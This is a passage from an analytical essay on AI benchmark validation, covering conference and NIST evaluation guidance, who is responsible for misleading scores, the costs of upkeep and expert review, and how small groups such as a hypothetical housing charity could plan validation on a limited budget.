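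MMLU came last with 5.5, while GPQA, the set of hard science questions, scored 11.0. Developers had quoted both when announcing GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini, without mentioning any difference in quality.

These scores mostly measure how well authors explained and packaged their work. Every criterion has the same weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as involving experts. Reuel and colleagues left it to specialists to judge whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. A bias test could therefore get full marks for defining bias and still mostly measure reasoning, as BBQ seems to. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that authors could raise their scores by meeting the easy criteria, but argue that even this would improve the benchmarks.

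More checklists followed in 2025, including those by Bean and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. The clearest change since then concerns the criterion that benchmarks include standardised metadata, a description of the data that software can read. Almost none of the 24 benchmarks met it, but NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, now rejects dataset papers without this metadata.

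### At release: what a conference can enforce

NeurIPS (2026) renamed its Datasets & Benchmarks track Evaluations & Datasets this year, and the organisers want papers to treat evaluation as a subject of research in its own right. Researchers submitting a new dataset have to host it on a site where it will stay available and attach a metadata file in the Croissant format. The main hosting sites generate the basic fields automatically. Researchers add the rest, including known biases, limitations, sensitive information and intended uses. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) offered them an online editor for these fields and a program that checks the file.

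The organisers ran their own checks after the May deadline and rejected papers without review if they clearly lacked a valid file. The NeurIPS call for papers also tells authors to state which claims their work supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations. This is close to the procedure Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend, but software can't check these statements.

The reviewers' instructions show the same difference. For a new benchmark, the mandatory checks in the NeurIPS guidelines cover anonymity, code and the dataset's files. Reviewers also have to assess the rigour of the task design and the choice of items, but they aren't instructed to answer a sample of items and check the results against the key. They are therefore more likely to catch an empty metadata field than a wrong answer key.

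Two of the rules could cause problems for benchmark authors. Under the call for papers, authors must submit code with the paper if its main contribution is something like a benchmark suite. The guidelines for reviewing benchmark papers only strongly encourage code and let authors explain why they left it out, so two reviewers could easily treat the same paper differently. Authors also have to make their datasets public if their paper is accepted. Reviewers can accept restricted access in rare cases, for ethical or public-interest reasons, so an author who wants to withhold items to prevent contamination would presumably have to argue that preventing contamination is such a reason.

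A conference has little power over authors after publishing their paper. The call for papers asks for datasets to remain available long term, but doesn't oblige anyone to correct them.

### During use: NIST's draft

On January 30, 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft guide written by the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The guide is voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, whether they work for the developer, an outside evaluator or an organisation that plans to use the system. It is therefore more useful to the council than to the charity.

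If the council followed the draft, it would first write down what it wants to measure and how it will use the result. It would then look for a suitable benchmark and record whether the benchmark measures this directly or only measures something related. The charity's test directly measures whether a model names the right rule and the next step, but it gives only indirect evidence of whether the chatbot will help tenants keep their homes.

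Next, the council would design the test procedure. NIST wants evaluators to make results comparable between models, keep the conditions close to real use and control costs. They also have to decide how much effort to put into getting the best performance from each model. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST considers internet access an especially important choice, because a model that can search the web may find the answers. The council would then run the test, track the results and look for bugs.

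The council's report would give a margin of error and avoid claims beyond what the council tested. NIST also suggests considering the release of results for each test item, and it lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what the model did, as an emerging practice.

Comments on the draft closed on March 31, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. An international guide from July still cites the January draft. NIST asked commenters which of the draft's practices were established and which were only emerging, so evaluators shouldn't treat it as settled.

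### What commenters wanted NIST to add

Researchers at Princeton University wanted NIST to treat an agent's reliability as an evaluation goal separate from its accuracy. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy on standard benchmarks rose steadily, but reliability, by the researchers' overall measure, improved only slightly. Agents often coped well with technical faults such as server timeouts, but could fail because someone had reworded a request.

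The other comment came from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups. The alliance had tried out the draft by using it to test whether language models steer homebuyers towards or away from certain neighbourhoods because of the buyers' race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) argues that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. If they don't think of discrimination at that stage, they can carry out every later step well and still miss it.

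The table shows what the main proposals would require of someone testing one model on the charity's 300 items. As before, it assumes that a run costs $3, checking an item takes five minutes and writing one takes half an hour.

| Addition | Proposed by | What the evaluator has to do | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs instead of one | Princeton | Repeat the test four times | $12 |
| Reworded questions | Princeton | Write one new wording of each item, check that it means the same, and run it | $3 and 25 hours of checking |
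| The model's confidence | Princeton | Ask how sure the model is of each answer and compare this with the results | Almost nothing |
| Severity of failures | Princeton | List what the model must never do, and search the transcripts for it | Some expert time |
| Equal treatment | NFHA | Ask each question in four versions that differ only in the tenant's group | $9 |
| Separate results for six groups | NFHA | Have 300 items about each group | 750 hours of writing |
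| Monitoring after release | NFHA | Keep grading a sample of real answers | Continuing staff time |

Repeating runs is cheap for the charity, but five runs of the most expensive set-up on GAIA would cost about $14,000. Asking for the model's confidence costs much less, and it matters for a chatbot that should send difficult cases to a human adviser. But if the answer key is wrong, a model that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, nearly all the agents' predictions of their own success became more accurate.

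NFHA wants tests for two kinds of discrimination, which take very different amounts of work. Disparate treatment means giving different answers to the same question because of who is asking. The charity can test for it by changing one line of each item. Disparate impact means treating everyone alike in a way that harms one group more. For instance, a chatbot might give all tenants the same poor advice about shared houses, which would harm recent immigrants more if they were far more likely to live in them. To detect this, the charity needs separate results for each group. If 30 of its 300 items concern disabled tenants and the model gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is 14 points either way. To match the whole test's 4.5-point margin, the charity needs 300 items per group, which accounts for the 750 hours.

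An outside evaluator who tests a model before release never sees its conversations with tenants, so the council or its supplier would have to do the monitoring. NFHA also points out that monitoring can break down if a company withdraws the model that grades the answers. The council could prepare for that by having the old and new graders mark the same answers before it switches.

NFHA asks NIST to "require" something in several of its proposals, but AI 800-2 is voluntary, so an evaluator could decline to test for discrimination even if NIST adopted the whole letter. The proposals would have more effect if a public body made them a condition of buying a system, as the council in this example could.

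### Guides for outside evaluators and for organisations

In July 2026 a network of government AI institutes finished its first guide to good practice, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Its *Best Practice* document builds on AI 800-2 but is written for a narrower audience, third-party evaluators who use tests that somebody else built. It doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results, and it refers readers elsewhere for most issues specific to agents.

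Before using a benchmark, these evaluators should read some of its items, find out how its author validated it, and consider whether it is too easy, too short or contaminated. If a model does the grading, they should compare its grades with human grades on a representative sample. They should start with small runs to catch bugs and keep complete logs.

Some of the advice would suit benchmark authors better than evaluators. The network wants evaluators to explain the choice of tasks and metrics, and to discuss the trade-offs in the benchmark's design. An evaluator who didn't build the test can learn this only from what its author published. If the charity never wrote down why it excluded letter-writing, the council's contractor can't report the reason.

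The guide also contains a rule of thumb that would make the charity's score less precise. Evaluators often try several prompts to find one that works well with a model, and if they use the same items to choose the prompt and to report the score, the score comes out too high. The network therefore suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune the prompt and the rest for the final result. With 300 items, that leaves 60 to 90 for the score, and the margin of error at 80% correct grows from 4.5 points to between 8 and 10. The network acknowledges in a footnote that the number of items matters more than the percentage. Tuning on 50 items and reporting on 250 would keep the margin at about 5 points.

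The network says that which steps evaluators with little money should do first is still an open question.

On August 7, NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for organisations that want to assess their own AI systems. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The draft describes a four-stage method for building an assessment out of several "events", as in an athletics competition. The council might use the charity's benchmark as one event and a supervised trial with real tenants as another. A benchmark score is then one piece of evidence among several, and the organisation decides how far the score bears on its own goals. Comments on the draft closed on October 6.

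NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on November 24 and invited comments until February 22. Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. NIST is covering more kinds of evaluation while its guide to benchmarks apparently remains a draft.

### The legal duty in Europe

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

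An evaluation has internal validity if the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test. The audit that could read only 44% of a model's answers, and marked the rest wrong, would lack internal validity. External validity means the result also holds in real conditions, and reproducibility means someone else can repeat the evaluation and get the same result.

A developer that has signed the code therefore can't rely on a benchmark just because it is popular. If OpenAI is right that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, a developer would struggle to show that a score on the full set has internal validity. It would have to find a better test or remove the broken tasks. The law creates some demand for sound benchmarks, but benchmark writers still have no legal duty to produce them.

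According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, smaller companies should have simpler ways to comply. This helps small companies that develop general-purpose models, but it doesn't apply to small evaluators or charities that write tests, since they have no duties under these rules.

### Who should answer for a misleading score?

Benchmark authors are the obvious people for standards to address, because they know where the items came from, which ones they dropped and why. They can also save others work by fixing errors themselves. If the charity corrects its deposit question once, a hundred evaluators don't each have to find the mistake. *BetterBench*, by Reuel and colleagues, is aimed at authors. It assumes that poor benchmarks mostly come from people who don't know what a good one requires, and gives them a checklist.

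Authors can't foresee every use of a score, so the American Educational Research Association and its partners make users responsible for any use the author hasn't supported with evidence. AI 800-2 and the TEVV-Athlon draft also assign most of the work to the people who run tests and act on the results.

Users, however, often can't see what they would need to check. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director could reasonably be expected to ask whether the benchmark's tasks resemble the team's work, but not to discover that some tests require a function name the task never mentions.

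Ganhotra would therefore put the duty on whoever publishes the scores, under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score wherever it appears, and would show how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what was done to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, had already warned that a lack of standard guidelines for evaluating and comparing models threatened the transparency of leaderboards.

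The rule would also apply to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but didn't disclose what the test contained or how anyone had vetted it. Developers do disclose some problems with public tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both noted signs of memorisation in SWE-bench scores in their announcements, while still reporting the scores.

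Leaderboards are a good place to apply pressure, because a few of them reach many readers and their operators can refuse to list a benchmark. But those operators depend on other people's audits. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published its conclusions about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task. To show a second score that excludes the broken tasks, a leaderboard's operators would have to repeat the audit, which for SWE-Bench Pro would cost about $71,500 at the rate assumed earlier.

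The three positions conflict less than they seem to, because authors, users and leaderboard operators know different things. It is fair to hold the charity responsible for its answer key, the evaluator for the settings of a run, and the council for deciding that 80% is good enough for tenants. Leaderboard operators should answer for continuing to list a test after somebody has shown it to be broken. Responsibility is harder to assign for work that nobody has done. If the charity never checked whether its scores predict good advice, and the council wants to rely on them for that, the council has to collect the evidence or decide without the scores, because it can't make the charity do a study the charity never promised.

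### When the authors have moved on

Many benchmarks outlast their authors' interest in them. A doctoral student may build one, graduate and take a job elsewhere, while developers keep quoting scores on it for years. Reuel and colleagues say that authors should check at least once a year that the code still works, keep a channel open for error reports, and label each corrected version. When authors stop maintaining a benchmark, they should announce its retirement, archive its data and documentation, and mark both as retired. Reuel and colleagues did not score benchmarks on retirement, because nobody can assess how well an author has retired a benchmark that is still active.

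All of this is voluntary, so nobody is formally responsible for a benchmark whose authors have left. Outsiders sometimes take over part of the job. Vendrow and colleagues corrected GSM8K, and Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings. But outsiders usually can't change the original files, so a corrected copy circulates alongside the faulty one under nearly the same name. The conference rule that keeps datasets available for the long term also keeps the faulty copy available.

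The sites that host the files are in the best position to help, since they could show a warning to everyone who downloads the benchmark, but none of the guides described here includes this recommendation.

The charity can prepare for this when it releases the test. It can list a shared email address as the contact instead of one employee's, and choose a licence that lets other people publish corrected versions. Parliament could change the notice period for evictions next year, which would make part of the key wrong, so the charity should also print a date after which nobody should rely on the scores unless a lawyer has rechecked the key.

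## Who pays, and whether stricter demands shut out small groups

The housing charity can add an expiry date to its answer key for free, but a lawyer then has to recheck the key every year. At five minutes an item, rechecking 300 items takes 25 hours. Three years of rechecks take as long as the lawyers' original 75-hour review.

Different people pay at each stage. The charity pays for the review, which costs $7,500 at the $100 an hour assumed so far. That rate is probably too low. According to *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025), medical, legal and scientific experts commonly charge several hundred dollars an hour for short contracts. At $300 an hour, the review would cost $22,500. Evaluators pay for the runs, which are cheap for the charity's test and expensive for agent benchmarks. The author handles upkeep, or volunteers do once the author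 has moved on.

When developers skip validation checks, people who rely on the benchmark's scores, even indirectly, can lose money. Suppose the charity wants to know whether its scores predict good advice. Advisers would have to judge five models' answers to 200 new enquiries, which takes about 83 hours at five minutes an answer. The charity can't afford the study, so it skips it. The council then buys the chatbot with the highest score, and a tenant who has never heard of the benchmark follows the chatbot's bad advice and loses a deposit.

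Evaluators also pay repeatedly for the same runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who each test the same models on the same benchmarks because the others published only an average. The article argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening benchmarks combined. Its figures don't support this for agent benchmarks, where shortening cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and using each result twice would halve them. Sharing looks better for benchmarks that require training new models, because nobody has a general way to shorten those.

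### What upkeep involves

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining inspect_evals, a public collection of more than 70 benchmarks rewritten to run on the Inspect harness. To keep up with new benchmarks, the maintainers organise volunteers into groups of five to ten engineers, who work for five weeks under a project manager. The volunteers plan each conversion, write the code and test each other's work in pairs. If eight volunteers each gave ten hours a week, one group would contribute 400 hours, worth $40,000 at $100 an hour.

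To check a converted benchmark, the maintainers run a leading model on it and compare the result with the published score. They investigate if the two differ by more than 5%. Abbas and colleagues say this happens fairly often, because benchmark authors don't publish settings such as the temperature. Leaving out one line of documentation can therefore create hours of work for someone else. The maintainers also have to repeat their manual tests whenever somebody updates the code.

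Volunteers who can't afford to run a whole benchmark test a random sample of it, costing up to $100 or covering 10% to 20% of the items. This saves money but causes false alarms. Suppose a 300-item test has been converted perfectly and a model scores 80% on it, with variation split evenly between items and runs, as before. If a volunteer checks 60 items, the result will differ from the published score by more than 5 points about one time in three by chance alone. Some of the differences that Abbas and colleagues attribute to missing settings may be due to chance, in which case the volunteers spent their time looking for errors that didn't exist.

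The UK AI Security Institute paid to develop and maintain the collection, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating volunteers. Abbas and colleagues don't give the amounts, so other groups can't base a budget on their experience.

Other projects also need many contributors. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) reports that more than 170 people contributed to MTEB, a collection of tests for text-embedding models. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) uses the term "maintenance debt" for the backlog of faults that somebody has to fix, or remove by dropping the task, to keep a benchmark valid. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench found problems in about a third of the benchmark by combining users' reports, reviews by AI agents and their own judgement.

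### What researchers know and what they do

*Position* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026) examined 672 programming benchmarks published from 2014 to 2025. About 46% reported no quality check, and 79.8% reported nothing about contamination. Both figures depend on what the papers mention, so authors who checked their items but didn't say so are counted as not having checked.

Cao and colleagues stress that the number of flawed benchmarks keeps growing, but this is mostly because researchers release more benchmarks every year. The number with manual checks rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025. The paper's yearly counts imply totals of about 204 and 315 benchmarks, so the share rose from 41% to 61%.

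They also wrote HOW2BENCH, a checklist of 55 practices, and asked researchers about each one. The questionnaire was open for a month in late 2024 and drew 49 valid responses from people who had published at least one paper, mostly in AI or software engineering. Of these, 21 had built a programming benchmark. Respondents chose one of four answers for each practice: important and I have done it, important but I haven't done it, unimportant but I have done it, or unimportant and I wouldn't do it.

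All 49 respondents agreed that a checklist would improve benchmarks, and more than 80% rated 47 of the 55 practices important. But over 40% thought it unimportant to record the hardware and software used in an experiment, and 16% didn't see the need to clean noisy data. Cao and colleagues report that researchers often skipped practices they knew mattered, such as repeating experiments, because of limited time or other constraints.

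The survey's four answer options don't include a reason, so the explanation about time must come from respondents' comments or the researchers' own interpretation. Since 28 of the 49 respondents had never built a programming benchmark, many who answered "I haven't done it" may never have had the chance. Lack of time is still a plausible explanation, but the survey doesn't show how many of the skipped checks would be done if there were more money. Respondents suggested that authors record how much time and money a benchmark took, which would help to answer that question.

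### Why too little gets spent

More money helps only if the people spending it have a reason to spend it on checking. A researcher gets a paper for releasing a benchmark and citations when others use it. Another three months of checking delays both and mostly benefits other people.

The charity has the same problem with its study of whether scores predict good advice, which costs $8,300 in advisers' time. Suppose 50 councils would each gain $1,000 from the result, or $50,000 in total, while the charity would gain $2,500 in donations and reputation. The total benefit would far exceed the cost, but the charity would lose $5,800. Economists call a result like this a public good, because many people can use it at once and its producer can't easily charge them.

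Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this into a formal model and add a reason to expect the problem to get worse. They start from an AI system's true quality q, which nobody can observe directly. Its benchmark score is

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where ξ is a systematic bias, for instance from contamination, ε is random error with variance σ², and B is the benchmark's validity. For a given true quality, the variance of the score is

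Var(s | q) = Var(ξ) + σ²/B²

so if validity halves, the random part of the variance becomes four times as large.

Validity comes from the items:

B = Σ ωⱼ φ(θⱼ − c)(1 − zⱼ)

Here ωⱼ is the weight of item j, θⱼ is its difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The exposure zⱼ ranges from 0 for an item that is new to models to 1 for one that has leaked completely or that developers have fully trained towards. The function φ is largest when an item's difficulty matches the best models' ability and falls on either side, because an item that all leading models pass, or all fail, doesn't help to tell them apart.

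Suppose a benchmark has two unleaked items, with difficulties 1 and 3 and a weight of 1 each, and φ is the bell curve e^(−x²/2). When the best models have ability 1, validity is 1 + 0.14 = 1.14. When their ability reaches 5, the first item contributes almost nothing and the second contributes 0.14. Validity falls to about an eighth of its earlier value, and the random variance becomes about 70 times as large. The benchmark's author then has to write an item with difficulty near 5 to restore it.

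Esposito and Zhang then assume that the cost of writing an item rises faster and faster as items get harder, because few experts can write questions that the best models fail. Each generation of models therefore makes the next set of items more expensive.

The last step compares what society would spend with what a private producer spends. Let V(B) be the value of validity to everyone, I the amount invested in it and C(I) the cost of that investment. Society should keep investing until the last bit of investment is worth exactly what it costs:

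V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A producer who receives only a share α of the value stops earlier, when

α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

In the charity's case α is 0.05, since it receives $2,500 of the $50,000.

Companies also have a reason to spend money influencing benchmarks. In an extension of the model, a company can raise the weight of items that suit its own system, which in practice may just mean getting them included. The company gains more from this when sales or regulation depend more on the score. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the market produces too few independent benchmarks and too many that favor their makers.

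### How far to trust the model

The argument about underinvestment is convincing because it assumes little more than that α is below 1, which is true of almost any public benchmark. The size of the underinvestment is unknown, and Esposito and Zhang list the value of α among the open questions.

The model assumes that the cost of new items rises, so it can't be evidence that it does. It also defines validity as the power to separate the best systems, which isn't what every reader needs. If all the leading systems passed the charity's test, B would be close to zero, but the council would have learned that any of them knows the rules well enough.

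Esposito and Zhang also conclude that publishing a benchmark's items lowers its validity, while publishing its procedures raises it. The conclusion about items follows from their assumption that publishing them affects validity only by exposing them to AI models and developers. Their model leaves out the repairs that become possible when outsiders can read the items. If it included them, publishing items could raise or lower validity, depending on which effect was larger.

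The evidence that expert judgement is scarce comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI systems. Its data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who on average earned 15% to 25% more per hour on micro1's tasks than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience.

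This is consistent with a shortage of experts who can do difficult evaluation work, but it doesn't show that benchmark items get more expensive as models improve. Showing that would require prices for comparable work over several years. The tasks also include training work, not just evaluation. The positive average premium is unsurprising, since professionals have little reason to take a second job that pays less than their first.

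micro1 has a commercial interest in these conclusions. Its website lists the first of the two authors of Esposito and Zhang's paper as the company's chief economist. According to micro1's *Ali Ansari*, a profile of its chief executive, the company supplies expert-led data and evaluation to leading AI developers and has annual recurring revenue of more than $200 million.

In a companion paper, *No Last Mile*, Ansari, Esposito and two colleagues (2026) argue that the economy will always need people to evaluate and correct AI, and estimate that this will occupy 5% to 7% of all labour in the long run. Their model assumes that the knowledge this work produces goes out of date at a steady rate and that only human labour can renew it, so the need for workers follows almost directly. But AI already does some of the checking, as in the audits by Tu and colleagues. Writing new questions that the best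 models get wrong is harder, and may well stay expensive for longer.

### The case that strict demands favour the rich

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small budget. If a conference required an expert review like the charity's, the $7,500 would be a quarter of a $30,000 budget but less than 1% of a $1 million budget. Some small teams would find a partner, some would write fewer items and some would give up, but nobody seems to have counted how many do each.

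Stricter demands may be most harmful to the kinds of benchmark that are already scarce. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024. China, India, Germany, the UK and the US produced at least 40% of the benchmarks. English was the most common language, even though the researchers excluded English-only benchmarks. Health made up 4.5% and law 3.8%.

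Translated English tests are not a good substitute for exams written locally. For Chinese, scores on a locally written exam correlated at 0.68 with human judgements of the models, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for translated tests. If stricter demands stopped a local team from writing its own exam, speakers of that language would probably be left with a worse one.

But the gap between languages opened before the recent wave of checklists and conference rules, so those can't be its main cause. Money, research jobs and market size are more likely causes. Wu and colleagues estimate that all these benchmarks cost more than $11 million, assuming ten cents per example. One of the charity's items takes half an hour to write, which costs $50 at $100 an hour, so the estimate is a poor guide to the price of careful work.

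Another worry is that developers will end up grading themselves because outsiders can't afford to test their models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that money now limits universities, government institutes and journalists before technical skill does. Testing six models three times each on PaperBench would cost about $171,000, and OpenAI made a cheaper version of that benchmark because many groups couldn't afford the full one. Gundlach and colleagues also worry about small academic groups, especially those that need to test many models. The evidence for these prices is much stronger than the evidence that outsiders are giving up.

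Losing outside evaluators could leave the public with less detailed reports on AI's social impacts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored how much detail reports gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. The scale ran from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluators' reports averaged 2.64.

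The comparison is biased towards the outsiders. A developer's report that never mentioned privacy got a zero for privacy. The researchers found the outsiders' papers by searching for each topic, so those papers nearly always had something to report on it. The gap shows that readers depend on outsiders for detail on these subjects, but not that outsiders who evaluate privacy do it three times as well as developers who evaluate it.

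Wealth doesn't explain which developers report most. Academic developers averaged 0.77 for their reporting at model release, while companies and non-profits both averaged 0.56. BigScience, an open research collaboration, scored 0.86, above OpenAI (0.74) and Anthropic (0.51) but below Google (1.30). One company employee told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

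Reuel and colleagues warn that new reporting duties could most burden small developers and organisations in the Global South unless they get support. The concern is reasonable, but the paper didn't measure it. It also applies to people who build models, whose costs differ from those of people who write tests.

### A test bench for Latin America

*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem from the perspective of a region that mostly buys AI from elsewhere. A model trained on pictures of European or North American farms may misidentify the pests on a Colombian coffee crop. It will still give a plausible answer, so without a local test nobody will notice the mistake.

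LatamBoard is a website where universities, public bodies, professional groups and companies can publish benchmarks under open licences and compare systems on them. It sorts tests by task, then subject, then variety of language, so a test of extracting information from Chilean medical records would have its own category. A ministry could use a test to check a foreign chatbot before buying it, and a local company could use the same test to improve its own product.

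Daniel and colleagues think the shortage comes from what they call the Access Problem. A benchmark needs someone who knows the right answers, an engineer to write the scoring, a statistician to choose a fair sample and a developer to make it run reliably. Doctors, farmers' advisers and lawyers have the knowledge that is hardest to replace, but can rarely do the other three jobs. Daniel and colleagues even say that no amount of money spent on the other three skills will help while these experts are excluded.

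That seems too strong, since a doctor with a grant can hire an engineer and a statistician. But the Access Problem shows how strict demands could harm a team without a grant. Most checks in this field require statistics or software, so each new demand makes the doctor more dependent on other people. Daniel and colleagues want technology that lets experts write benchmarks directly, and say nobody has solved this yet.

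The proposal also underestimates upkeep. Its slogan is that people build a benchmark once and measure with it forever, but a third of Terminal-Bench needed attention, and medical guidelines change. Daniel and colleagues offer contributors recognition and publicity but don't say who will maintain the tests or pay for the computing. The paper presents a plan for LatamBoard and, without measurements, does not yet show that it works.

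### What small teams gain from standards

A shared standard saves a small team from inventing its own methods. If a charity writes its test for Inspect, it gets software for running models and recording their answers, and anyone who already uses Inspect can run the test. The inspect_evals contributor guide explains which checks the code has to pass. A charity with one part-time programmer benefits from this much more than a laboratory with its own evaluation team.

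Comparable results also let groups share the cost. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* points out that models soon become obsolete and companies rarely share them, while many groups can use the same benchmark for longer. If 50 councils relied on the charity's $7,500 review, it would cost $150 per council, whereas commissioning a separate review for each would cost $375,000 in total. The councils would save this money only if they could see what the lawyers checked, which a documentation standard lets them do.

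Standards might also give an unknown group credibility. A council that has never heard of the charity could see from its completed checklist that three lawyers had reviewed every item. So far readers show little sign of rewarding good documentation, since developers have quoted MMLU as readily as the better-documented GPQA. It will help small teams compete only if buyers, journals and leaderboard operators start asking for it.

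### Who should pay?

The person who pays for validation usually gains some control over it. The table compares the main proposals.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who gains influence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Governments and foundations | The funder, who chooses the subjects | The money stops when the benchmark comes out |
| Developer-funded audits | AI developers | The developer, unless someone else picks the auditor | Nobody audits tests that developers don't care about |
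| Government testing | Taxpayers | The agency that selects the tests | Few tests get in |
| Shared repositories | Funders and volunteers | The maintainers | One mistake spreads to every user |
| Demands scaled to the stakes | Whoever relies on the score for a serious decision | Whoever decides what counts as serious | People use a lightly checked test for more than it can support |
| Ranked checklists | The author | The people who rank the practices | Authors ignore everything below the top rank |

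Grants are the best way to fund a public good, because the funder doesn't need to earn the money back. They should cover upkeep as well as release. For the charity, five years of annual rechecks would add $12,500 to the $7,500 cost of the review. It is hard to tell whether existing grants are large enough, because Abbas and colleagues name their funders but don't say how much each gave.

AI developers can pay for reviews that no small group could afford. OpenAI paid for the review behind SWE-bench Verified, which gave everyone a better benchmark, but it also chose which test to review and how much of its later audits to publish. Developers could instead pay into a fund and let an independent body choose the tests and the reviewers. That body could also pay for tests in languages and subjects that matter little to the developers' sales.

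Esposito and Zhang prefer publicly funded institutes with legal protection from the companies they test. The institutes would keep the test items in use secret, publish their procedures and recruit the best experts. Esposito and Zhang add that such experts may currently be paid less than their work is worth to society. They may be right, but a company that supplies experts would benefit if governments believed this, so someone without a stake in the market should estimate what the work is worth. NIST's small AITE program already tests models at public expense.

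Shared repositories cost less because they reuse existing work. Batzner and colleagues built one such collection of results, Every Eval Ever. Abbas and colleagues want a similar database of trusted results, but they warn that a central collection can spread one error to many studies and lead everyone to test the same few abilities.

Repositories can exclude small groups too. The inspect_evals team gives priority to benchmarks that have citations, come from major laboratories or academic groups, or are difficult for leading models. The charity's test might meet none of these criteria. The team also tries to fill gaps in the collection and accepts submissions from individuals, so the charity could still submit its test if it found someone to write the code.

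Ranking the demands takes even less effort. HOW2BENCH marks each of its 55 practices as highly important, important or optional, and Cao and colleagues don't expect a benchmark to satisfy them all. The ranks help an author decide what to leave out. However, they reflect only importance, so a small team can't tell from them which valuable checks take an afternoon and which take a month.

Requiring more validation for higher-stakes uses changes who has to pay. The charity could release its test for research after the lawyers' review, with a clear statement that nobody has checked whether the scores predict good advice. A council that wanted to rely on the scores for real tenants would then have to pay for the $8,300 study. If 50 councils split the bill, each would pay $166. Each council would still save money if the other 49 paid without it, so a national association or a government department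 would probably have to collect the money.

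## Planning validation on a small budget

The housing charity has $12,000 to validate its 300 items, which won't cover everything described so far. It should order the steps so that early ones can make later ones unnecessary. It first narrows its claim, then looks for an existing test that would support that claim. If nothing fits, it looks for faulty items in its own test, estimates how many it has missed, and only then pays for runs. Runs come last because some of them have to be repeated whenever an item is reworded.

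### A smaller claim, or somebody else's test

Narrowing a claim costs nothing. The charity needs the $8,300 study in which advisers judge answers to new enquiries if it wants to claim that a model gives tenants good advice, but it needs only sound items and a paired comparison to claim that one model names the right rule more often than another in common English disputes. The narrower claim would be less useful to councils, but the charity can afford the evidence for it.

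An existing test might already support that claim, but a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for searching the contents of benchmarks. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and a language model writes three sample questions that would test it. The software searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmarks for those closest in meaning to the samples, and a model then removes the obviously irrelevant ones. A search takes about five seconds.

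When the team searched for items about writing functions in Python, a model acting as judge rated 87% of the results relevant. For Go, another programming language, it rated 10% relevant. A company that writes its software in Go should therefore put little weight on a high "coding" score from these benchmarks. Tests of the same subject can also rank different models first. Models that came top in a multiple-choice test on Hinduism could rank near the bottom when asked to complete a passage about it.

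The tool can miss relevant items and return irrelevant ones. On school and university subjects, it found 42% of the items known to be relevant, which Diddee and colleagues attribute to overlap between the subjects. An empty search therefore doesn't prove that no suitable test exists. For specific everyday requests, the judge rated only 56% of the results relevant, and its ratings can be too generous. On one set of requests, it gave the results an average relevance of 0.88, while people gave them 0.58, so the charity has to read whatever the tool finds. If the results are mostly law exam questions, the charity still has to use its own items.

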